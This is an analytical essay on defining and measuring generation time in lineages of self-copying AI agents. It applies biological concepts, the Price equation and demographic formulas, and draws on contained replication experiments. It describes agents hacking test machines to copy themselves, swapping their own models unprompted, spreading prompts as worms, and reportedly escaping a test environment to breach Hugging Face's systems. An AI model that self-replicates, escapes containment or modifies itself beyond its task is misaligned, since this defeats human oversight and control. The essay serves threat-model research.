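# Generation time in self-copying AI agents: definitions and estimates

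## Self-copying AI agents and the idea of a generation

A self-copying AI agent is a software agent, built on a language model, that can set up another working agent like itself on another machine without a person carrying out any of the steps. If the new agent can do the same, the two belong to a lineage, a chain or tree of agents descended from one ancestor. Biologists describe lineages of bacteria, viruses and animals partly by their generation time, the mean age of parents when their offspring appear, because it affects how fast a population can grow and adapt. Applying the idea to AI agents takes some care because a bacterium starts a new generation only by dividing, while an agent can also rewrite its own instructions or retrain its own model, and its later copies can carry those changes.

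### The parts of an agent

A language model only takes in text and returns text, so it needs a program around it to act on a computer. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) described an arrangement that later work has mostly kept. The program sends the model a prompt that states a goal and lists the available actions. The model answers with an action. The program carries it out, adds the action and its result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back, repeating this until the task ends. Such an agent has four parts.

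| Part | What it is | Does a copy need it? | How it can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The numbers learned in training that fix how the model responds; a file of tens to hundreds of gigabytes or more | Yes, or a connection to a machine that has them | A fine-tuning run (further training), or a swap for another model's weights |
| Scaffold | The program that gives the model tools, memory and a loop of action; some papers call it a harness | Yes | An edit to the code |
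| Prompt | The goal and standing instructions | Yes | An edit to the text |
| Stored notes | Whatever the agent has written down for later use | No, though a copy may work better with them | Every time the agent writes |

A copy also needs a machine with software to run the weights. A parent can install that software afresh each time, so it is more a part of the copy's environment than something the copy inherits. Zhou and Freeman (2026) give a result for this step alone in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a report from the AI company Anthropic. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights) got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

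A copy can get its weights from its parent or from a public repository. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) defines copying as the transfer of prompts, weights and harness. In most of the successful runs, the agent transferred its own weight file. In a smaller number, it downloaded the same weights from Hugging Face, a public repository of models, although nobody had suggested this. Instead of the weights, such a parent in effect passes on an address, which works only as long as the repository hosts the file.

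An agent's weights can also change more easily than their size suggests. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reported that the testing lab Irregular had seen agents replace their own underlying model with another. This changes every weight in one step, without training.

### Open weights and rented models

Whether an agent can copy all of itself depends on who holds the model's weights. Some developers publish them, as Alibaba does with many of its Qwen models, and anyone with a large enough machine can run them. Others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their main models on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets a program send text to the model and receive its reply. An agent that depends on an API can copy its scaffold, prompt and notes, but not the weights.

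In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) mainly chose open models for their tests because if OpenAI shut down the server behind one of its models, an agent built on that model and the agent's replica would stop together. Under their working definition, a replica must be a separate, running copy that has the same functionality as the original and survives if the original goes down. On a similar definition, a copy is a separate running agent that can act and copy itself after its parent stops. An API-dependent agent can outlive its parent, but the company that runs the model can stop the whole lineage at once. The company can also update the model, which changes every agent in the lineage at once without any of them inheriting the change from another.

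Air and colleagues also tested a case in which the parent and its replica were different models. Claude Opus 4.6, whose weights Anthropic has not released, did the copying, but the weights it copied were those of an open Qwen model. It produced a working replica in 29 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse (81%). When the same Qwen model did the copying itself, it succeeded in 9 of 47 runs (19%). Judging by that record, the replicas Opus made would succeed only about one time in five. Both rates come from easy targets that the researchers built for the purpose, each with a single weakness and no layers of defence, and would presumably be lower on the open internet.

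The agent in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixed arrangement. It installs its own open-weight model wherever it finds a graphics processor (GPU) able to run one. On weaker devices it installs only a scaffold, which sends its queries to one of the machines running a model. If that machine goes down and no other takes over, the scaffold has no model to use. Whether to count the scaffold as a copy is partly a matter of definition, and the answer changes how many generations an experiment has produced.

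### From "autonomous replication and adaptation" to the tests of 2026

The phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation", usually shortened to ARA, comes from Kinniment and colleagues, who worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They counted a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it could do four things by itself:

- make money;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
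- install its own weights and scaffold on new systems and improve itself;
- notice that a strategy was failing and try another.

"Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks" deliberately left the theft of weights from a developer out of its definition of autonomous replication and adaptation, so that the threshold would remain useful where the weights had already leaked. The four agents tested, built on GPT-4 and Claude, completed only the easiest of 12 tasks. Generation time matters mostly for adaptation, and the paper already described future copies that would fine-tune themselves and write better scaffolds.

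METR returned to the subject in November 2024 with its rogue replication threat model. According to Air and colleagues, the model treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

Most experiments since then have tested something narrower than ARA. Pan and colleagues found that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves from start to finish, but the copying took place in containers on the researchers' own server, and the agent could already reach the target. One commentary, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, noted that this falls short of METR's threshold even though the agents moved their weights and scaffold and recovered from errors. No agent in the test had to earn money for its next machine. Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute divided the ability into four parts in their 2025 test suite,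 RepliBench: obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, deploying them on new machines, and staying there. They judged that the five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the components.

Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

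By late 2026 several groups had shown end-to-end copying in contained tests. Air and colleagues started one agent with one prompt, and it led to a chain of three further copies across machines on three continents in under three hours. The researchers had rented and prepared every machine in the chain, so the agents had little searching to do and nothing to pay for. Guan and colleagues ran their agent 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. They number copies by descent from Generation-0, and the deepest lineage reached seven generations (the mean was 5.1). They had planted common weaknesses throughout the network, which made it easier for lineages to continue, but the small number of machines limited how far they could go.

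Zhou and Freeman reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole sequence. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. The tests were simplified, with some security steps removed, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records a further objection. Critics say the experiments do not show self-replication at all, because the controlling model ran elsewhere. This is the earlier question about the weak device, and it is reasonable to ask it of any count of copies.

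As of the end of October 2026, there was no publicly known self-sustaining population of self-copying agents in the wild, though a small, slow one might go unnoticed for some time. Mint's *From smart TVs to ovens* says that Anthropic's experiments do not establish that widespread autonomous replication is happening in the real world, and Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, still described it on 31 October as something to come. OpenAI agents did escape a test environment earlier in the year and break into Hugging Face's systems, but Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* describes them leaving notes for one another, which is different from starting new copies.

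### Heredity, variation and selection

The three ingredients of evolution by natural selection are not unique to living things. The blogger alexwasburne, who has a doctorate in theoretical biology, points out in *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI* that tools also have branching histories, from the obsidian blade to the sword, the scalpel and the butter knife. People copied those tools, whereas the agents in an agent lineage would copy themselves.

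Imagine four agents, A, B, C and D, that all carry the same open weights. A starts on day 0. It makes B on day 2 and C on day 5. B makes D on day 4.

Heredity means that offspring resemble their parents because they received something from them. Suppose A has written a note about which software version works on a certain kind of machine. B and C receive the note from A, and D receives it from B. An agent's copy can inherit what the agent learned, unlike a human child. Digital Trends compares this to the theory of Lamarck, the naturalist who held that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. In one of Anthropic's tests, instances of the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B read notes left by earlier instances, and their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, although the model itself did not change. Notes help most when the next task resembles the last one, which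 is more likely in a contained test than on the open internet.

Variation means that members of the lineage differ in something they pass on. On day 3, B becomes a variant by editing its scaffold to check for free disk space before it sends the weights anywhere. D inherits the check, while C, which came from A, has the old scaffold. In living things, new variation comes largely from copying errors. Copies of computer files are normally identical to the original, so most new variants in an agent lineage would come from edits, good and bad, that agents make to themselves.

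Selection happens when variants leave different numbers of copies. If the disk check prevents failed transfers, B and D will copy themselves more often than A and C, and eventually most of the lineage will have the check, even if no agent aims for this. The experiments show that the model, which copies can inherit, can make this kind of difference. On the same easy target and the same type of processor, Air and colleagues got a working replica in 33% of runs with Qwen3.6-27B and 13% with its sibling Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, excluding refusals. In a lineage that contained both, Qwen3.6-27B would tend to take over, other things being equal.

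### Why the length of a generation matters

Selection acts through differences in copying, so it can have little effect until agents have copied themselves. In a simple example, a month starts with one agent on the old scaffold and one on the new. No agent stops, free machines never run out, and each agent makes one copy per copying interval (the time from the start of one working copy to the start of a copy that it makes), so each kind doubles every interval. The interval is five days with the old scaffold and four with the new. After 30 days, the old kind has doubled six times, to 64 agents. The new kind has doubled seven and a half times, to about 181 if growth is smooth, and the share of agents with the disk check has risen from half to 74%.

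If both scaffolds took ten times longer to copy themselves, 50 days for the old one and 40 for the new, the new scaffold would have the same relative advantage. But its share at the end of the month would be only about 53%, because the lineage would have had hardly any generations in which to spread the edit. Fast copying is also not enough by itself, since a lineage with no variants would remain unchanged even if it copied itself every minute.

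The calculation counted each new copy as a generation. By day 10 in the four-agent example, D might also have made three changes to its own prompt, and C might have finished one fine-tuning run. The line from A through B to D would then include two copies, four edits (B's disk check and D's three) and no fine-tuning runs. The line from A to C would include one copy, no edits and one fine-tuning run. On the first line, a generation would take five days if each copy counts as one, and two and a half days if each edit does. If each fine-tuning run counts as a generation, none would have passed.

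These events also affect the lineage differently. D's three edits changed D without adding an agent, and if D stops on day 11 with no offspring, the edits are lost. C's new weights will pass to every copy C makes, but C has made none so far.

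## What counts as one generation: a copy, an edit or a fine-tuning run

Two copies and four edits separated A from D in the four-agent example, while one copy and one fine-tuning run separated A from C. Which of those events were generations depends on what a generation has to do. In biology it has three jobs, and each gives a test:

- New individual: after the event there is one more agent than before, and it can keep acting and copying itself if its parent stops.
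- Inheritance: an earlier change in the parent would show up in the new agent, because the parent passed it on.
- Separate selection: parent and offspring can meet different fates, so one can leave many copies while the other leaves none.

A new copy passes all three tests. When A made B on day 2, there were two agents instead of one, B had A's files, and either could have stopped while the other kept running. But B was still identical to A, so selection could not favor either one. Even so, a plain copy gives the lineage one more agent in which a useful change might arise.

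When B added a disk check to its own scaffold on day 3, it did not produce a new individual, because there was one B before the edit and one after. If B had instead put the check only into D's files while setting D up, the edit and the copy would have been one event, much as most mutations in bacteria arise when the cell copies its DNA.

Whether a fine-tuning run counts as a new generation depends on what happens to the old weights. If an agent replaces its old weights with the new ones, it has changed, but it has no descendant until it copies itself. If it keeps running on the old weights and starts a second agent on the new ones, the second agent is a descendant and can compete with it. If the new weights are stored on a disk and no agent runs them, the file is at most a potential descendant.

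### Replicators, interactors and dandelions

Biologists and philosophers have argued over the same points for genes, viruses and plants. Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976) centers on the replicator, which is roughly anything that gets copied. Genes are his main example, and bodies are the vehicles that carry them. In *Individuality and Selection* (1980), the philosopher David Hull paired the replicator with the interactor, a thing that interacts as a whole with its environment in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others.

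In an agent lineage, the weights, scaffold, prompt and notes are replicators, and the running agent is the interactor. The inheritance test applies to replicators, and the other two tests apply to interactors. When a bacterium divides, both multiply together, but in software either can multiply without the other, which causes most of the hard cases. For example, a backup copies replicators but starts no new agent, and a server can run twenty agents from one weight file.

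An aspen sends up new trunks from its roots, so what looks like a grove may be one connected plant. Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) treats the difference between reproduction and growth as a matter of degree. For things made of many cells, Godfrey-Smith looks at whether the new one starts from a bottleneck such as a single cell, whether only some parts of the parent can reproduce, and how closely the parts work together as a whole.

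An agent's copy starts from the parent's full set of files, so it has no bottleneck like the single cell from which an animal grows. This probably matters less than it would in an animal, where the bottleneck is important largely because a mutation in that first cell ends up in every cell of the new body. An edit to an agent's scaffold can affect the whole agent at once. Dependence on shared hardware matters more, since two agents that cannot run without the same server are closer to two trunks of one aspen than to two separate trees. Godfrey-Smith also allows for things that reproduce only with the help of outside machinery, as viruses do, so an agent's need for somebody else's hardware does not by itself rule out reproduction.

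Many dandelions set seed without fertilisation, and the seedlings are genetically almost identical to the parent. In *What Are Dandelions and Aphids?* (1977), the ecologist Daniel Janzen argued that the evolutionary individual is the whole clone, and that a new plant is only growth. By the same reasoning, a thousand agents with identical weights and scaffolds would be one large individual, and a new generation would begin only when an agent changed something heritable.

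There is good reason to count the members of a clone separately if selection can act on them separately. Dandelion plants die one at a time, and a mutation in one plant passes only to that plant's own seeds. The same goes for agents on separate machines. If a whole clone counted as one individual, so would a flask of bacteria grown from one cell, yet microbiologists routinely time each division and learn a good deal from it.

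### Changes acquired during an agent's life

An animal's eggs and sperm come from a separate line of cells, which changes in the rest of the body generally don't reach. Agents have no such barrier, so B and C could differ because A had three more days to change before it made C. A long-lived parent's later offspring might carry dozens more changes than its early ones, although all are one copy away from the parent.

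This also applies to bad changes. If A wrongly records that a certain kind of machine is unsuitable, C will start with the same mistake.

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) describes AI systems that change without reproducing. Developers retrain and update today's large language models, and the improvements accumulate from version to version. Rainey calls this "persistence without descent" and likens it to Lamarck's theory. He treats AI systems that reproduce, vary and evolve in lineages as a separate possibility. A self-copying agent could change in both ways, and a single generation time would then describe only part of that change.

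### How Avida counts generations

Avida is a research platform in which small computer programs copy themselves, with errors, and compete for processor time. Its users have had to choose how to count generations of software. Avida's programs are only loosely comparable to AI agents, because they are short lists of instructions and do not plan their own changes.

*Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations* (2016) defines one generation as the time a population of N organisms takes to produce N offspring. Offspring count whether or not they carry a mutation. Avida measures time in updates, and by default the population executes an average of 30 instructions per organism in each update. A generation typically takes 5 to 10 updates, or 150 to 300 instructions per organism.

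Once the population in that study is full, each newborn replaces the organism in a randomly chosen cell, sometimes its own parent. After as many births as there are cells, about 37% of the organisms present at the start would still be alive by chance, so generations overlap.

*Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) used populations of 400 and counted 400 births as a generation, but some individuals survived from one generation into the next. This overlap was a problem because the analysis used the Price equation, which assumes that each generation completely replaces the one before. The equation splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to differences between parents and offspring. The researchers got around the problem by recording every survivor as its own parent.

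The same method would work for an agent that edits itself. Friday's agent would count as the offspring of Thursday's, and any edits in between would appear as differences between parent and offspring. This simplifies calculation, but it counts survival as reproduction, and anyone who uses it for agents should say so.

Avida also gives each organism a generation number. A setting in Avida's source file *cPhenotype.cc* controls whether a division raises this number for only the offspring or for both parent and offspring. A related setting treats the parent as a second child and restarts some of its clocks.

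The choice makes a large difference even in a lineage of four agents. If only the offspring's number goes up, A is in generation 0, B and C are in generation 1 and D is in generation 2. Guan and colleagues also number copies of their agent by descent this way. If the parent's number goes up too, all four agents are in generation 2 by day 5, because A has copied itself twice and B once. The average generation number is 1 under the first setting and 2 under the second, for the same events. Raising both numbers suits a bacterium, which splits into two cells that could each be called the parent. An agent normally keeps its notes and continues its work after it makes a copy, so raising only the offspring's number makes more sense.

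### Copies or heritable changes?

The case for counting copies has four premises:

1. Natural selection changes a lineage when some variants leave more descendants than others.
2. An agent gains a descendant only by copying itself. An edit in place or a fine-tuning run that replaces the old weights leaves the number of agents as it was.
3. The number of copies in a line of descent therefore limits how far selection can have shaped it.
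4. Generation time is useful because it indicates how quickly selection can act.

The case for counting each copy as one generation assumes that a lineage can improve only through copying, which is open to doubt. An agent could write ten versions of its prompt, try each on a sample task and keep the best, perhaps within an afternoon. Later copies would inherit that prompt, so the lineage would have improved through variation and selection inside a single agent. However, the agent chooses the test, and a prompt that scores well on it may not help agents survive and copy themselves elsewhere, and could even leave fewer copies.

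The rival case starts from the same interest in adaptation:

1. People want to know an agent lineage's generation time mainly in order to learn how fast its inherited traits can change.
2. Copies of files are normally exact, so nearly all new heritable differences come from edits and fine-tuning.
3. Each of these changes can pass to every copy that the agent makes afterwards.
4. The pace of inherited change therefore depends on how often agents change themselves.

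Counting each heritable change as a generation ignores how changes spread. In a lineage of a thousand agents, a useful edit starts in one agent. Unless the agents share files, it reaches a larger share of the lineage only as that agent's descendants multiply. Biologists distinguish mutation from reproduction for this reason. A human child typically carries dozens of new mutations but is only one generation removed from its parents. Heritable changes also have no natural unit. Fixing a comma and rewriting the whole scaffold would each count as one generation, and an agent that made its edits in smaller pieces would appear to evolve faster.

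I think a copy is a better definition of one generation than an edit or a fine-tuning run, mainly because copies are easier to count and match what biologists mean by a generation.

 Even so, a count of copies leaves out how much new variation the lineage has produced, and the Price equation gives a way to keep track of both. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in a form that amounts to this:

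change in the average trait = covariance of relative fitness and the trait + average change from parent to offspring

Relative fitness is an agent's number of descendants divided by the population's average, and the second average gives more weight to parents with more offspring. Suppose that 20 of 100 agents have the disk check. Over some period, each of those 20 makes one copy and the other 80 make none, so 40 of 120 agents have the check. Meanwhile, 8 of the 80 add it by editing their own scaffolds. That brings the total to 48, or 40% of the population, up from 20% at the start. If every survivor counts as its own parent, as in the Avida study, copying accounts for 13.3 of those 20 percentage points and editing for 6.7.

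### Harris's model: one design step at a time

Harris goes on to build a model in which AIs design their successors while humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. Time moves in steps, and one step is one act of designing a successor. Write Q(n, m) for the probability that program m, if it proposes any successor, proposes program n. Write f(m) for m's fitness, which here means the computing resources that humans allocate to its descendants. Then:

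amount of n at the next step = the sum, over all programs m, of Q(n, m) × f(m) × amount of m now

The whole population advances together, one step at a time. Each program exists for only one step and can continue into the next only by proposing a copy of itself as its successor. A plain copy and a complete redesign therefore each take one step and count as one generation.

Fitness need not rise in this model, since each program in a line could design a slightly worse successor. To rule this out, Harris adds "locked" copies. A locked copy has the same fitness as the program that made it and produces only further locked copies. Harris proves that the population's average fitness converges to the highest reachable value if every program has at least some fixed probability of producing a locked copy and there is an upper limit on the fitness that programs can reach.

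Plain copies add no variation, but they can preserve a design that works while other agents try out changes. In a simple example, a program has fitness 2, so whatever it passes on doubles at each step. One tenth of its output is locked copies, and nine tenths is a redesign that, like all its descendants, has fitness 1. One unit of the program produces 0.2 units of locked copies and 1.8 units of the redesign in the first step. The locked copies then double at every step while the redesign stays at 1.8 units, so they make up 64% of the population after five steps and 98% after ten. Without them, the population would have dropped to fitness 1 and stayed there.

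The model is less useful for measuring generation time in self-copying agents because it gives every program the same fixed time to produce a successor, whereas a plain copy and a fine-tuning run may take very different times. If a copy took one day and a redesign took seven, locked copies could go through seven generations for each redesign, which would favour them far more than the model allows. Harris also acknowledges that the model leaves out communication between AIs, merged code and the reuse of parts of earlier systems, which several of the hard cases involve.

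### Hard cases

Agents often start temporary sub-agents to do part of a task. A sub-agent that stops when the task ends and leaves no copies is more like a cell in the parent's body than an offspring, even if it received its prompt and tools from the parent. Body cells occasionally start their own lineages. Rainey points to transmissible cancers, such as a venereal tumour of dogs, whose cells escaped the control of the animal they arose in and now evolve as they pass between hosts. Likewise, a sub-agent would count as a new generation once it can keep running and copy itself without its parent.

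A restart from backup usually adds no generation. If an agent saves its files on day 6, stops on day 8 and restarts from the backup on day 9, there is still only one agent, which has lost two days of changes. If the original is still running when the backup starts, the restart adds a generation, because there are now two separate agents and the second is a copy of the first as it was on day 6. The copying interval ends when the second agent starts, so it includes the time the files spent in storage, just as the interval between two plants includes the time a seed lies in the soil.

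When many agents share one set of weights, each may have its own scaffold, prompt and notes and can pass on changes to them, but none can evolve different weights. If the parent's machine hosts the weights, an agent that depends on it stops working when the parent stops, so it fails the test for a new individual. If a third machine hosts them, the agent passes, as an API-dependent agent does. The scaffold-only installations in Guan and colleagues' experiment can pass or fail, depending on which machine hosts the weights they use.

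*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines self-replication as deploying a complete replica, with its weights, code and runtime environment, on other machines or clusters, but its test counts extra replicas of a running service that the agent starts on a managed cluster. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Claude Sonnet 4 both created replicas in all ten trials of a task that required handling a surge in requests, with totals of 66 for Qwen and 20 for Claude. The agents were given a working cluster and access to its controls, so they did not have to find or pay for machines. Since one agent ordered all the replicas in a trial, together they would add at most one generation to its lineage.

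When a new agent's weights come from a public hub rather than from its parent, it still inherits the parent's scaffold, prompt, notes and choice of model, but not any fine-tuning the parent did on its own weights. In terms of weights, the two are more like siblings, because both got theirs from the hub. The event still counts as a copy, but a study should record where the weights came from, since a lineage that always downloads them cannot accumulate fine-tuning.

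A change can also spread without copying. Suppose a thousand agents read their instructions from the same shared file, and one of them rewrites it. All thousand change at about the same time, although no new agent has been created. This is one edit, and counting it as a thousand would greatly exaggerate the new variation. There can also be no selection between the old and new instructions, because no agent still uses the old ones. A bad edit harms the whole lineage at once. The copying interval would be a poor guide to how fast such a lineage changes.

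Developers can merge two related models, for instance by averaging their weights, and an agent that runs the merged model may inherit from both lineages. The test of inheritance allows for two parents, as it does for animals that reproduce sexually, but the generation number becomes ambiguous. If one parent is in generation 3 and the other in generation 7, the offspring could be in generation 4 or 8, or in generation 6 if the parents' numbers are averaged first. Harris's tree can't represent such an agent, because every program in it has a single parent.

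*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) showed in controlled testbeds that a prompt can keep spreading from one existing agent to another while the agents' weights stay where they are. The prompt is the replicator and the agents are its hosts, so one generation runs from the prompt's arrival in one agent to its arrival in the next. Because no agent has reproduced, these events should be counted separately from copies of agents.

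### A rule for reporting

Anyone who reports generations of agents should name the event counted, and should give the copying interval, the editing cycle and the fine-tuning cycle separately. "Seven generations" then becomes "seven successive copies" or "seven adopted edits". For the four-agent lineage up to day 10, the report would look like this:

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Four-agent lineage |
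| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying interval | A working copy starts | A copy that it makes starts | 2 days (A to B), 5 days (A to C) and 2 days (B to D) |
| Editing cycle | An agent begins to write a change | It adopts or drops the change | Four adopted edits; B's took at most 1 day, and D's three took at most 6 days in total |
| Fine-tuning cycle | An agent begins to gather data | It puts the changed weights into use | One run, by C, which took at most 5 days |

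The copying intervals average three days, which is also the mean age of the parents when their copies started. The other two rows give only upper limits, because the example records when the agents finished their changes but not when they began them. A study should log both times and include changes that agents tested and dropped, since those took time too. If a lineage has had no fine-tuning runs, the entry should be "none observed" rather than zero, which would suggest that fine-tuning takes no time.

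## Measuring generation time when parents do not age or die on schedule

The mean age of parents in the four-agent lineage was three days, but that figure depends on when the counting stopped. Agent A was still running on day 10, and one more copy on day 30 would have raised the mean to almost ten days. Most animals stop breeding within a fairly predictable span, so an observer can wait until they finish. An agent may go on making copies until somebody shuts it down or its machine fails, and the standard definitions of generation time give very different values for such a parent.

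### Survival, birth rate and growth

Demographers describe a life history with two functions of age, which they write as x. Survival, l(x), is the probability that an agent is still running at age x. If half of all agents last at least ten days, l(10 days) is 0.5. The birth rate, m(x), is the average number of copies per day that an agent of age x makes if it is still running. Their product is the number of copies per day that a newly started agent can expect to make at age x, allowing for the chance that it won't get that far. Adding this up over all ages gives R0, the mean number of offspring over a life:

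R0 = ∫ l(x) m(x) dx

A population grows if R0 is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1, but R0 does not measure how fast it does so. An agent that makes two copies in its first hour and one that makes two in its second year both have an R0 of 2.

Timing comes in through the growth rate, r. In a population that grows steadily, the group of agents that started x days ago was smaller than today's group by a factor of e^(−rx). Today's copies all have parents in those earlier, smaller groups. The contributions of parents of every age, each scaled down by that factor, therefore have to add up to one copy for each copy that starts today:

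1 = ∫ e^(−rx) l(x) m(x) dx

This is the Euler–Lotka equation, and its only unknown is the growth rate. It can rarely be solved with algebra, so *Constructing stage-structured matrix population models from life tables* uses the usual method, in which a computer tries growth rates until the right-hand side equals 1.

Three measures of generation time follow from these quantities, and people often use the doubling time as a fourth.

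| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cohort generation time | ∫ x l(x) m(x) dx ÷ R0 | Mean age of the parent, over all the copies that a group of agents of the same age will ever make |
| Mean age of parents | ∫ x e^(−rx) l(x) m(x) dx | Mean age of the parents of the copies that start on one day, in a steadily growing population |
| Growth-rate generation time | ln(R0) ÷ r | Time in which the population grows by a factor of R0 |
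| Doubling time | ln(2) ÷ r | Time in which the population doubles |

In *A Unifying Framework for Estimating Generation Time in Age-Structured Populations*, Jonasson, Harkonen and colleagues (2022) reviewed seven well-cited works and found that researchers had repeatedly reinvented many of the same equations. They traced ln(R0)/r to Louis Dublin and Lotka in 1925, and found all three measures of generation time in Brian Charlesworth's *Evolution in Age-Structured Populations* (1994).

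*A New Approach to the Generation Time in Matrix Population Models* (Bienvenu and Legendre, 2015) defines generation time as the average time between births along a living individual's ancestry, traced back from its own birth to its parent's birth and so on. In the models studied, which sort a population into classes such as age or size, this equals the mean age of parents. This definition also fits a lineage of agents most naturally, since it follows the line of descent from the first agent to a living one.

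If a cell always splits in two at exactly 20 minutes old and never dies earlier, all four measures give 20 minutes. This is why microbiologists can often use "doubling time" and "generation time" interchangeably. The measures give different values when parents survive reproduction or reproduce at irregular times, and a self-copying agent would probably do both.

### An agent that never ages

Suppose that agents make copies at a constant average rate b, whatever their age, and that shutdowns also come at a constant rate d. Copying and shutdown are random, so an agent that has run for a year has the same prospects as one that started this morning. Survival is then l(x) = e^(−dx) and the birth rate is m(x) = b. Putting these into the formulas gives short results:

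- R0 = b/d, and r = b − d
- cohort generation time = 1/d
- mean age of parents = 1/b
- ln(R0)/r = ln(b/d)/(b − d)

An agent that makes one copy a day (b = 1) and has a shutdown rate of 0.1 per day (d = 0.1) lasts ten days and makes ten copies on average. The cohort generation time is 10 days, ln(R0)/r is 2.56 days, the mean age of parents is 1 day, and the population doubles every 0.77 days. If the shutdown rate drops to 0.001 per day, the cohort time rises to 1,000 days and ln(R0)/r to 6.9 days, but the mean age of parents is still 1 day and the doubling time falls only to 0.69 days. As d approaches zero, the cohort time grows without limit.

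Jonasson and colleagues proved that in a growing population, the mean age of parents is always the shortest of the three measures of generation time, the cohort time is the longest, and ln(R0)/r lies between them. The order reverses in a shrinking population, and all three are equal in a population of constant size. The order depends on growth because newer agents outnumber older ones when a population grows, so most new copies have young parents. In the example above, half of all running agents are less than 17 hours old.

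When birth and shutdown rates are constant, the shutdown rate has no effect on the mean age of parents. More shutdowns mean that fewer agents reach old age, which lowers the mean age. But the population also grows more slowly, so there are fewer new agents relative to surviving ones, which raises the mean age and exactly offsets the first effect. Jonasson and colleagues found the same thing when they held the birth rate at 0.5 a year and varied yearly survival between 0.5 and 0.8. The mean age of parents stayed at 2.96 years, while the cohort time rose with survival. When they instead held survival at 0.8 and raised the birth rate, the cohort time stayed at 4.77 years and the mean age of parents fell.

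The cohort time is also hard to interpret. Bienvenu (2019), in *The equivocal mean age of parents in a cohort*, points out that 1/d is also the average lifespan. If it were the age at which a typical parent reproduces, parents would on average reproduce at the age at which they die. The cohort time is this high because a long-lived parent has many offspring and is counted once per offspring. Bienvenu's alternative averages the ages at which each parent reproduces, then averages over parents, so that each parent counts once. With b = 1 and d = 0.1, this gives about 5.5 days instead of 10. In 3,871 published models of real plants and animals, the two figures differed by about 20% on average, and by more than 30% in a quarter of the models.

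### Choosing a measure

The mean age of parents is the right measure of generation time for the speed of adaptation, because it determines how much a change in reproduction affects growth. If a change makes parents of every age produce slightly more offspring, the growth rate rises by the proportional increase in offspring divided by the mean age of parents. This is the ecologist Jean-Dominique Lebreton's result, as generalised by Bienvenu and Legendre.

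Suppose an edit lets a variant make 1.1 copies a day while other agents make one, and both are shut down at a rate of 0.1 per day. The variant's growth rate is then 1.0 per day instead of 0.9. This advantage of 0.1 per day is the 10% gain in copying divided by one day. If the variant starts as half of the population, it makes up 73% after ten days. Dividing the 10% by the cohort time of ten days would give an advantage of only 0.01 per day and a share of about 52%.

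Jonasson and colleagues also recommend the mean age of parents for general use. *Age × stage‐classified demographic analysis* recommends the cohort time as a measure of the time scale of a life history, because the calculation follows an individual over its lifetime. The two recommendations serve different purposes. The cohort time helps someone who has found one agent estimate the period over which it is likely to have made its copies, but it is a poor guide to how fast the whole lineage is changing.

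The formula ln(R0)/r gives the time a population takes to grow by a factor of R0, the average number of offspring per lifetime. Bienvenu and Legendre suggest it for ecological questions. In the example, an agent takes a lifetime to make ten copies, but the population grows tenfold in 2.56 days because the copies also make copies. The doubling time is enough for questions about capacity, such as how soon a lineage would fill the machines available to it. At 0.77 days per doubling, one agent becomes about a thousand in under eight days.

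The backward path can also include events other than births. Bienvenu and Legendre note that whether researchers count a plant's vegetative spread as reproduction depends on what they are studying, and that their method gives the average time between events of any chosen kind. *A General Formula for the Generation Time* (2013), an earlier version of their paper, extends the definition to any process in which some events renew the things it describes. For agents, one could count both copies and adopted edits as events. If every agent makes one copy and adopts three edits a day, and the edits on average neither help nor hurt copying, a line of descent gains about one copy and three edits per day.

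### The effect of a setup delay

A new agent takes time to copy itself because it has to find another machine, move its files there and get a model running. Contained tests give some idea of how long that takes. Even a short delay has a large effect on the formulas.

Let each agent spend a time a on setup, then make copies at random at an average rate b, with no shutdowns. The Euler–Lotka equation becomes r = b·e^(−ra), and the mean age of parents works out as a + 1/r. With b equal to one copy an hour:

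| Setup delay | Growth rate per hour | Doubling time | Mean age of parents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | 0.69 hours | 1.0 hour |
| 1 hour | 0.57 | 1.22 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 5 hours | 0.27 | 2.6 hours | 8.8 hours |

A delay of one hour makes the average parent 1.8 hours older. One hour of this is the delay itself. The rest comes from slower growth, which means older agents do a larger share of the copying. The doubling time increases by only about half an hour, so using it as the generation time would give an error of more than a factor of two. The cohort time and ln(R0)/r have no finite value in any of these rows, because an agent that is never shut down makes an unlimited number of copies.

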